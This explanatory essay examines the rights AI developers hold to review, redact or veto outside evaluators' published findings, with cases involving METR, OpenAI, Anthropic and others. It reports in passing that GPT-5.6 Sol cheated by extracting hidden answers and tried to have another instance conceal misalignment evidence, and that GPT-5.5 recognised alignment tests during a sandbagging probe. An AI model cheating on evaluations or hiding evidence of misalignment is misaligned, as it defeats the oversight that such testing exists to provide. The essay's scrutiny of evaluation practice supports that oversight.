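# Disclosing Developers' Review Rights over External AI Evaluators' Published Statements

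## Outside testing of AI models and the rights a developer can hold over the report

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or carrying out AI research with little human help. Outside organisations check or extend some of this testing, and many publish their findings. The company whose model they test, the *developer*, often has some control over what they publish. It may see the text in advance, propose changes, strike out confidential passages or refuse permission to publish. A *review right* is any right the developer has to see or affect the text before publication. Readers cannot tell which of these rights applied unless the evaluator or the developer discloses it.

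### Who tests, and what they need from the developer

An *external evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Research groups do much of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and SecureBio tests models on virology. Commercial evaluators include the security firm Irregular. Government evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

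Several outside organisations may test the same model. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, questioned AI companies, OpenAI listed five that had tested early versions of its model o3. Both government institutes tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one also examined chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. METR measured how well the model worked on its own. Apollo tested for strategic deception, and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested the model's ability to carry out simulated network attacks and exploit software vulnerabilities.

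Some evaluators run no tests of their own and instead check the developer's tests and reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes this from work that applies the assessor's own methods. OpenAI asked for such a review in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had deliberately trained the model towards harmful uses to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat this work, so outsiders reviewed the method and results. A reviewer in that position works mostly from the developer's internal material, so confidentiality terms cover most of what the reviewer could write about.

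Evaluators can do some testing without a developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports and labels the developer's part in each. Twelve carry the label "Partnership". The three with "No company involvement" all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable weights. Anyone who wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer to grant access, and often needs more than the model itself. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" variant, the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

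Reading a model's chain of thought can change how an evaluator interprets a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, which is all an outsider with ordinary access would have seen. But Apollo also read the reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison runs.

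Developers share such material under a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator from revealing specified information without the developer's consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

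These duties cover much more than the report. In a post about how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) described using six levels of secrecy and giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Its staff may not comment on AI companies based on non-public knowledge. The post also lists confirming that METR does *not* have access to something as an easy mistake, since a few such denials would let a listener work out what it does have access to.

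### Where the findings appear

The results of outside testing can be published in three forms. The evaluator may publish its own report, and the developer may describe the tests in its *system card*, the document it publishes with a model. GPT-5.6 Sol has both. METR published its evaluation on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. The third form is the *attestation*, a signed statement in which an evaluator certifies a result whose details are partly or wholly unpublished.

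Of these, an attestation most requires readers to trust its wording. Readers of a full report can compare the conclusion with the evidence and disagree, but an attestation gives them little besides the conclusion. If a developer has persuaded the evaluator to replace one adjective with another, readers can't tell from the attestation.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the wording of a reported result can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR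 published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. An attestation that gave only "about 11 hours" would have accurately reported one estimate, but its readers would have had no way to learn about the other two.

Parts of a long report can come close to an attestation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Where that evidence is missing, readers have to rely on METR's word and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

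### The rights, from weakest to strongest

Suppose an evaluator drafts the sentence "the model exceeded the threshold on 3 of 10 tasks", where the threshold is the level at which the developer has promised extra safeguards.

| Right | What the developer may do | What can happen to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice right | Read the text before publication, with no power to change it | The evaluator prints it as drafted. The developer has had time to prepare a reply. |
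| Comment right | Propose changes that the evaluator may refuse | The developer asks for "2 of 10", arguing that one success came from a faulty task. The evaluator checks and decides. |
| Redaction right | Have specified information removed, usually because it is confidential | "The model exceeded the threshold on [removed] tasks." |
| Approval right, or veto | Forbid publication until it agrees to the text | The sentence stays unpublished until the evaluator accepts "the model approached the threshold on some tasks", or it never appears. |
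| Writing the summary | Describe the findings in its own words, in its own document | "External testers found that the model's abilities in this area remain limited." |
| Withdrawal right | Leave the evaluation before publication | There is no sentence, and perhaps no sign that anyone ran the ten tasks. |

With notice and comment, the evaluator decides what the published report contains. A redaction right gives the developer some of that control, and how much depends on what the contract lets it remove. If the right covers only named trade secrets, the developer probably can't remove a score such as "3 of 10". Anthropic's right over the October assessment, however, covered any non-public information, which includes unpublished test scores.

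This is why a developer without a veto can still shape a report heavily. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported on the French technology site Clubic that METR's team could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. METR's assessment, published three weeks later, fits that account. Anthropic left the top-level conclusions alone but removed most of the key evidence for them. A *redaction statement*, in which the evaluator states whether removed material mattered to its conclusions, partly made up for the loss. METR had secured the right to make one.

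Unless the contract limits the grounds for refusal, a developer with an approval right can block publication without claiming that the text contains protected information, and its silence has the same effect as a refusal. OpenAI held an approval right over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its published contract excerpts require written approval for publications by outside assessors.

When the developer writes the summary, it need not include any of the evaluator's own wording. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its system cards carry excerpts "mutually agreed upon or written", with OpenAI having the final say over the content. In some cases it writes its own summary of the evaluator's key findings, and it shares planned summaries with the evaluator before release. Sharing them gives the evaluator something like a notice right over the developer's text, which reverses the usual arrangement.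 The table's ranking is only approximate here, because an evaluator whose findings the developer paraphrases may still be free to publish a separate report, while an evaluator under a veto is not.

Withdrawal comes last because it removes the whole document. If readers never hear of it, it is a *silent exit*.

One evaluator can be under several of these rights at once, because they tend to apply to particular information rather than to whole organisations. OpenAI chose four arrangements from the Future of Life Institute's list when asked which ones governed publication by its evaluators. Evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish without permission, while pre-release results fall under an NDA or need prior approval. Whether an evaluator can publish "3 of 10" without permission can therefore depend on when it ran the tasks and which version of the model it used.

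### Good and bad reasons for the same edit

Developers have good reasons to read a report before it is published. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for them to check that the report contains no sensitive intellectual property. Evaluators make factual mistakes, and OpenAI reviews outside publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. Review can also catch hazardous details, such as an exact account of how a model got past a difficult step in growing a pathogen, which would help someone stuck at that step.

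The illegitimate reason is to weaken or remove a true statement that could safely appear, because it makes the developer look bad. A review right sets what the developer may do to the text, but the edit looks the same whatever the motive. A developer might strike the number from "3 of 10 tasks" because the score would help a competitor work out how the model was trained, or because the score is embarrassing. It might ask for "reached" in place of "exceeded" because the scores exactly equaled the threshold, or because "reached" sounds milder. The same person may have both motives.

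A small edit from 2025 shows how hard they are to separate. METR (2025) had reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and recommended clearer criteria for the company's risk thresholds. METR's draft cited differences between the published paper and an earlier version to show how OpenAI had followed up. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference, saying that it treats pre-release drafts as confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit and reported that its conclusions had not changed. Companies commonly keep drafts private, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had another motive. Still, readers lost a comparison that would have helped them judge how OpenAI responded to criticism.

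Confidential information and the evidence readers need overlap most on the most important questions. Anthropic described its redactions in the October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic. Rivals would want detailed evidence on that question, and the public would need it to check METR's conclusions. Redacting that evidence makes the conclusions harder to check, even if Anthropic's reason is sincere.

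Some contracts try to limit the reasons a developer can give for requesting redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." The word "simply" means that OpenAI can still request the redaction of an unfavourable finding if it is also confidential, and much of what an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential. Another term in the agreement probably offers firmer protection, as it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

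### Where the practice started

Evaluators began with much less than this. In early 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some people came to think of it as an auditor. METR corrected them in 2024 in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asking readers not to regard either model as "audited". METR did all of the work under NDA and had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform deployment decisions.

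The testers' access was also limited. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, they could not fine-tune the model and never had the released version, which had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. METR lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023, so the public learned something about the results. But METR had no right to disclose confidential findings, so it needed the companies' consent to publish any of them.

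## Approval before publication, and whether an unused veto matters

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release, including some of the terms that allow it to block an evaluator's report. The excerpts are in an appendix to its post on external testing. OpenAI calls them illustrative, leaves out part of the text and doesn't name the evaluators who signed the agreements, so the contract covering any particular report may differ.

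### What OpenAI's contracts require

One clause on research publications covers the evaluator's "work product", meaning whatever the evaluator creates or discovers in the job, such as test scores and written analysis. The evaluator either keeps the right to use this material for research and education or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. The licence option implies that OpenAI owns the results under some of these contracts.

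The right applies only if the use is not commercial, the use does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without its prior written permission, and the evaluator submits the text for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing anything. A report that contains no confidential information therefore still needs OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI had wanted only to protect confidential information, the ban on disclosing it would have been enough. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its reasons for refusing.

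The same clause makes every output of a "non-public model" confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovers by using one. Whether a model counts as non-public depends on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish. If an evaluator tests a model a month before launch and publishes a week after launch, the model counts as public. But the definition treats each version and snapshot separately, and evaluators often test several. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it began with an early checkpoint (a saved state of the model during development) and later received the one that OpenAI declared final. Under these terms, results from a checkpoint that OpenAI never released would stay confidential after the launch.

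A broader, general confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI that the evaluator obtains while doing the work. It also covers the evaluator's work product, with no exception for released models, so an evaluator that signs it agrees that its own findings are OpenAI's confidential information. The clause exempts information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it.

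The clause also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator under such a contract may therefore need OpenAI's consent even to tell readers that OpenAI has a veto. If a report doesn't mention a veto, readers can't tell whether the developer had none or the evaluator wasn't free to mention it. Because OpenAI published the excerpts, anyone may now quote the wording, but an evaluator that confirmed signing it would probably still be disclosing a term of its own agreement.

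OpenAI has given this consent at least some of the time. METR disclosed the company's review in its report on GPT-5, three months before the excerpts came out. OpenAI lists that report among the publications it reviewed beforehand, so it had reviewed the disclosure too.

Another excerpt seems to come from a different kind of contract. It uses the term "Researcher" instead of "Supplier" for the evaluator, and it is more permissive.

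| Material | "Supplier" excerpts | "Researcher" excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the version the public can use | Written approval required | Free to publish in noncommercial research |
| Results from an unreleased version | Confidential, and written approval required | Written approval required for two years, or for as long as the material is a trade secret |
| Terms of the agreement | Confidential | Not mentioned |
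| Information more than two years old | No time limit given | Free to publish unless it is a trade secret |

The two-year limit probably helps historians more than people deciding whether a current model is safe. METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025 and on GPT-5.6 Sol less than eleven months later. The exception for released versions is more useful because it lets an evaluator repeat its tests after launch and publish the results without asking the developer. It also matches OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute about tests of released models.

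*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

### METR's notes on independence

METR has told readers more about OpenAI's veto than they could infer from the contract excerpts alone. Its reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each include a "note on independence" with a long footnote. In the latest, from June 2026, METR states that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" because METR had received sensitive information.

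According to METR's footnote, OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on public information. This veto is narrower than the one in the "Supplier" excerpts, which cover every publication, and it looks more like the "Researcher" terms.

METR also had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidentiality and intellectual property, and would not approve conclusions about safety. METR reports nothing to suggest that OpenAI behaved otherwise. But METR contrasts this understanding with OpenAI's legal right, and the understanding depends on the goodwill of the people who hold it. If the relevant staff left, or if a report threatened a launch, OpenAI could still exercise its right under the contract.

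OpenAI also describes its review more broadly than METR does, because it includes factual accuracy, which is harder to separate from conclusions. A developer could sincerely object that one of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol was inaccurate, and removing it would change what readers took from the report. It is a little odd for the communications team to be involved if the only aim is to protect secrets, though that team would also need to coordinate the timing of a launch.

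METR goes on to say that it made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review, nor any other changes that it considered problematic. That leaves room for changes that METR considered harmless, and for GPT-5 there is a list of some. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, posted it in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had redacted

- further details and specific language about its "assurance checklist"
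- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that it gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before it published.

Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also defended the review as reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The checklist is probably the most important of the three. It contains questions that METR asks a developer because tests alone can't answer them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published summaries of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. Their exact wording matters, since "no direct pressure" is a weaker assurance than "no pressure".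 Even a fair summary may omit a qualification that a specialist would have noticed. Longer extracts of the model's reasoning would also have let specialists judge for themselves whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

METR barely changed the footnote between November 2025 and June 2026. Under the earlier version, METR could freely publish whatever depended only on "access that is now public". The later version replaced "access" with "information", and METR doesn't explain the change. "Access" suggests a test that anyone could now repeat on the released model. "Information" would also cover a developer's written answers once they were public, but it less clearly covers a score that METR obtained before launch and nobody else has published.

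METR also replaced "this pilot" with "this evaluation" when it called the work an excellent step forward. The change may mean nothing, but by then METR had reported on three OpenAI models in under a year while OpenAI had the right to approve the text. The understanding about how OpenAI would use that right was still informal.

The footnote also asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide, because OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. Readers who heed this should treat the report as the honest opinion of a well-informed group that needed permission to share part of it.

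### How much of a report the veto covers

A right to block only the conclusions that depend on non-public information is less limited than it sounds when much of the argument rests on such information, as it does for METR's main conclusions.

METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anyone with the released model and the same tasks could make a similar measurement, so METR could probably have published that figure even if OpenAI objected. But METR's main concern was what OpenAI might build over the next six months. It extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's models, after shifting its estimate 60 days into the past to allow for the possibility that OpenAI already had similarly capable models in-house. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then adopted a more cautious upper bound of 20 hours, which it still considered too low to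 pose the catastrophic risks it was studying.

Readers can follow that calculation, but they can't check all of its assumptions. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later supplied confidential information that made METR more confident that the 20-hour bound was justified. The other entries in the table of assurances summarise what OpenAI asserted, but the entry for this assumption records only that OpenAI shared confidential information.

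The GPT-5.6 Sol report relied even more on private evidence, because METR did not trust its own time-horizon estimates. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this largely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI had the legal right to block the report's most important conclusion.

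As models become too capable for the tests that outsiders can run by themselves, evaluators will need more internal evidence from developers to reach any conclusion about risk. A veto limited to non-public information will then cover more of each report, even if the contract stays the same.

### Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries

METR's recent summaries for Anthropic describe a different arrangement. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says that it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the initial summary. Anthropic could then "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the final version, which Anthropic printed in its system card.

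Anthropic could edit the text directly, which goes beyond a right to comment. METR could presumably have refused to sign wording it disagreed with, and Anthropic could presumably have left the text out, since it was going into Anthropic's own document. In practice each side probably had a veto over the shared text, so the arrangement doesn't fit neatly under any single right.

METR discloses the arrangement plainly, but the note gives readers less information about the result than the notes on OpenAI's models do. OpenAI had to approve METR's text, and METR assured readers that this had not changed its conclusions or tone. Anthropic could edit METR's text, but the three-sentence note contains no such assurance. METR's post also reproduces the final text from the system card, so readers have no earlier draft to compare it with and cannot tell whether Anthropic changed any wording.

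The scope of the Opus 5.5 evaluation lowers the stakes somewhat. METR assessed whether AI was dramatically accelerating AI research at Anthropic, and said explicitly that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR did give an opinion on the developer's threshold.

The same note appears at the top of METR (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus 5.5 summary. METR based that assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and on background knowledge about trends and earlier models. METR's own tests complemented this evidence. Its earlier summary for Claude Mythos 5, published in June (METR, 2026), opens with the evidence and no note on independence, so someone who reads only the opening can't tell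 whether Anthropic had the same right to edit.

In November 2026, METR published two texts about the same version of an Anthropic model within four days, under different review terms. The longer one was its October assessment, which Anthropic could redact but not veto. The other was a summary for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which METR (2026) notes Anthropic could review and edit. METR explains that the snapshot it tested for the summary appears in the assessment as "Model 3 Early", and it directs readers to the assessment for its broader view, which drew on much more internal information. Readers who open only the system card miss this fuller account, which Anthropic had less power to reword.

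### Why a veto can matter when nobody uses it

METR says that OpenAI's review changed no conclusions, and there is no evidence that OpenAI rewrote the findings. A critic can believe METR and still think the veto matters, because a veto can affect what evaluators write before any review, and because OpenAI may not yet have had a reason to use it.

An evaluator who needs the developer's approval to publish has a reason to choose the milder of two accurate phrasings, since it is less likely to start a dispute and more likely to be approved quickly. Deadlines add to the pressure. METR first received access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of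 control* lists the published version as dated 19 November. A dispute over one paragraph could easily have taken up the five days between the preliminary report and publication.

METR's assurance can't rule out this kind of softening, because it covers only changes that METR made because of OpenAI's review, not sentences that METR never put in the draft. The writers may not know what they would have written under a different contract.

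The published reports suggest that METR did not soften its findings very much. METR wrote that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. It also reported that the incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. These facts are embarrassing for OpenAI's product, and OpenAI would have wanted to remove them if it had been using its veto to protect its reputation.

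METR's interpretation of those facts is harder to judge. It called them reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, reasoning that a company that detects and reports ordinary misbehaviour would probably detect worse tendencies too. It also warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. The argument is sensible, and METR may well have written the same paragraph with no veto in place. But an evaluator that wanted to keep OpenAI happy could also have written it, and readers can't tell whether that motive influenced METR.

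Softening would affect many reports a little, but a developer could also leave ordinary reports alone and veto only a disastrous one. Suppose a developer has 100 models evaluated over several years, and five of the evaluations find a danger serious enough to stop a release. If the developer blocks only those five reports, it leaves its veto unused 95 times out of 100. Every published report is accurate, and anyone who investigates them will find no interference. But the public receives none of the five warnings, and such warnings are the main reason for having outside evaluators.

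In this example, the veto doesn't make the 95 published reports less reliable, and someone who reads one still learns the truth about that model. But readers can no longer take comfort from the absence of bad news, because they would see none whether or not there was any. The situation is worse if the developer uses the threat of refusal to get milder wording. Readers might then see 100 reassuring reports without being able to tell which five are misleading.

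OpenAI's approval of METR's three reports so far is weak evidence of how it would treat bad news just before an expensive launch. All three reached broadly reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had no obvious motive to block them. METR considered further incremental development beyond GPT-5 unlikely to pose the risks it had studied, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement, and did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol reached the "Critical" threshold.

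Readers also depend on the parties to tell them whether anyone has used a veto. METR's statement that its conclusions did not change appeared in a post that OpenAI had to approve. If OpenAI had insisted on changing a conclusion that rested on confidential information, it might also have had the right to stop METR from telling readers. That possibility is no reason to doubt METR's statement, since nothing in the terms obliged METR to write a reassurance it didn't believe.

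METR's repeated footnote partly compensates for this. Some internet companies regularly state that they have received no secret government orders, so that users will notice if the statement disappears. METR's assurance can work similarly. If a future note described OpenAI's review but left out the sentence about conclusions and tone, careful readers would ask why. This only works if METR keeps the wording stable and somebody compares the versions. Readers also learn nothing from it about a report that is never published.

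### METR's defence, and the alternatives to a veto

METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential, and "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report doesn't reveal those details by accident. It also favours trying out the mechanics of outside evaluation without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship. METR seems to imply, though it doesn't say so outright, that it would have lost access if it had refused the review. A developer with no protection against leaks would share less, and the public would get a worse evaluation.

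METR used benchmark scores and incident reports from OpenAI in its GPT-5.6 Sol report. Without them, it would have had time horizons that it didn't trust and much less basis for a conclusion about risk. A reader may reasonably prefer a better-informed conclusion even if OpenAI could have blocked it.

Even so, this justifies less control than OpenAI had. To check for secrets, a developer needs to read the draft and have the right to remove any secrets in it, but it doesn't need the right to withhold approval from a conclusion. If the informal understanding accurately described what OpenAI wanted from the review, OpenAI would have given up little by writing that understanding into the contract.

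By late 2026 both companies had agreed to terms closer to this while granting deeper access. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers something close to internal access. According to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), they may publish their conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information. In November OpenAI signed agreements with several evaluators who will work inside the company. One of them, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI may read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions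 meaningfully affected its conclusions.

These agreements weaken the claim that evaluators must accept a veto to get access, at least for now. They don't prove that METR could have refused one in August 2025, when an evaluator negotiating alone had less to bargain with. By November 2026 OpenAI was under pressure it had not faced a year earlier. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same. He adds that OpenAI presented the new agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

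OpenAI has also kept some power to refuse confirmation. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain such conditions publicly was an essential part of the pilot, whereas the 2025 excerpts made the terms themselves confidential.

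Transluce accepted a stricter limit on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one, but it may not publish any results about them. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious warning would reach people with some authority over the company, but not the public. Developers often use their most capable models internally before they release them, so a dangerous ability could well appear first in a model whose test results Transluce may not publish.

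## Redactions and withdrawals that readers cannot see

A developer that gives up its veto can still affect what the public learns about its models. It can make the evaluator remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and some agreements let it withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. METR has worked under both conditions and has published many of the terms.

### Who decides the reason for a redaction

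A developer may want a passage removed because it describes something hazardous, because it contains a commercial secret or because it is embarrassing. Few people would accept embarrassment as a reason, so a developer that is embarrassed will cite hazard or secrecy if it can. Often it can do so honestly. This paragraph is from an invented evaluation report:

> We gave the model 40 attempts to break into a simulated company network. *In 31 of them, the developer's misuse filter ended the run before the model reached the network.* The model did not succeed in any attempt.

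The sentence in italics might help an attacker work out what triggers the filter, or a competitor learn something about its design. It is also embarrassing for the developer, who left the filter on during a test of what the model can do.

Suppose the developer cites public safety and the evaluator deletes the sentence. The rest is still true, but readers will believe that the model failed 40 times, when it had only nine real chances. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, 40 failures would let a reader conclude with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 7% of the time. Nine failures would only show that it succeeds less than about 28% of the time. Readers will also blame the model's lack of skill for failures that the filter caused, which would be a serious mistake if somebody stole the model and ran it without a filter.

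A smaller edit would have protected the filter just as well. Readers would get the number they need from "Nine attempts ran to completion," and an attacker would learn almost nothing. But the developer has little reason to look for such wording, so the evaluator has to propose it and the developer has to agree.

The developer usually decides which ground applies, because it holds the right and knows which information is sensitive. Anthropic's right over METR's October 2026 assessment didn't require a ground, though Anthropic gave one. Outsiders can check a stated ground only if they have read the removed text. METR has done this for some of Anthropic's own reports.

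### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it makes a case about how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic can redact its own report before publishing it and can also ask METR to remove confidential information from the review.

The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerns the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By sabotage Anthropic meant a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the complete report and the redacted version, and asked it to comment publicly on the planned redactions as long as it revealed nothing confidential. In a section called "Redaction decisions", METR considered

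- the nature and scope of the redactions
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. It cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse, and METR agreed that those reasons applied to the removed text. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers couldn't know whether the unmarked passages were complete.

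METR considered only one set of redactions material to its assessment, and it recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted material. These redactions covered Anthropic's reasons for ruling out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The published report now states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that adjusts for better algorithms. Readers don't see the estimate, but they learn that METR found it reassuring and could not directly verify its accuracy.

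Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction suggests that a developer's private assurance can be wrong without any intent to mislead. Readers cannot catch such mistakes in assurances they never see, and Anthropic's other answers to METR's checklist remain unpublished.

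In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic had redacted five passages and given a ground for each. For four, the ground was "intellectual property protection". METR accepted those labels overall, but noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth, and METR would have added "operational security". Both corrections were small and exposed no hidden motive, but no outsider could have made them without reading the removed text. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

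After Anthropic reviewed METR's text, METR rephrased one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in scale and training. The criticism seems to be METR's objection to Anthropic's claim that the two models were very similar. METR thought they differed enough that good behaviour by Opus 4.5 was not strong evidence about Opus 4.6. Readers can see that the two organisations disagreed, but they can't judge who was right without knowing how large the differences were. METR disclosed the edit and stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

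Criticism can also disappear because the developer has fixed the problem. An early version of METR's 2025 review raised 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version, the only one readers saw, raised nine minor and three significant issues, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. In 2026 METR began publishing its original review alongside the updated one, with a list of the issues it had dropped. METR (2026) recommended reading the original, which covers the report as METR first received it.

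### Facts that never entered the report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR found no marked redactions there to comment on, but it noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But five participants had first given answers that implied higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which fifteen participants put the chance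 below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The survey's lowest answer was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as not believing the model met the threshold.

Anthropic's sentence made the survey sound more reassuring than it was, even though Anthropic had redacted nothing. The March report had similar gaps. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. METR published the figure but did not review whether each such fact belonged in Anthropic's report. A review of redactions covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed.

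METR (2026) concluded in May that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but let METR publish it without redactions. This is stronger evidence of Anthropic's restraint than approval of a flattering review would be, although METR did accept Anthropic's conclusion.

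### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

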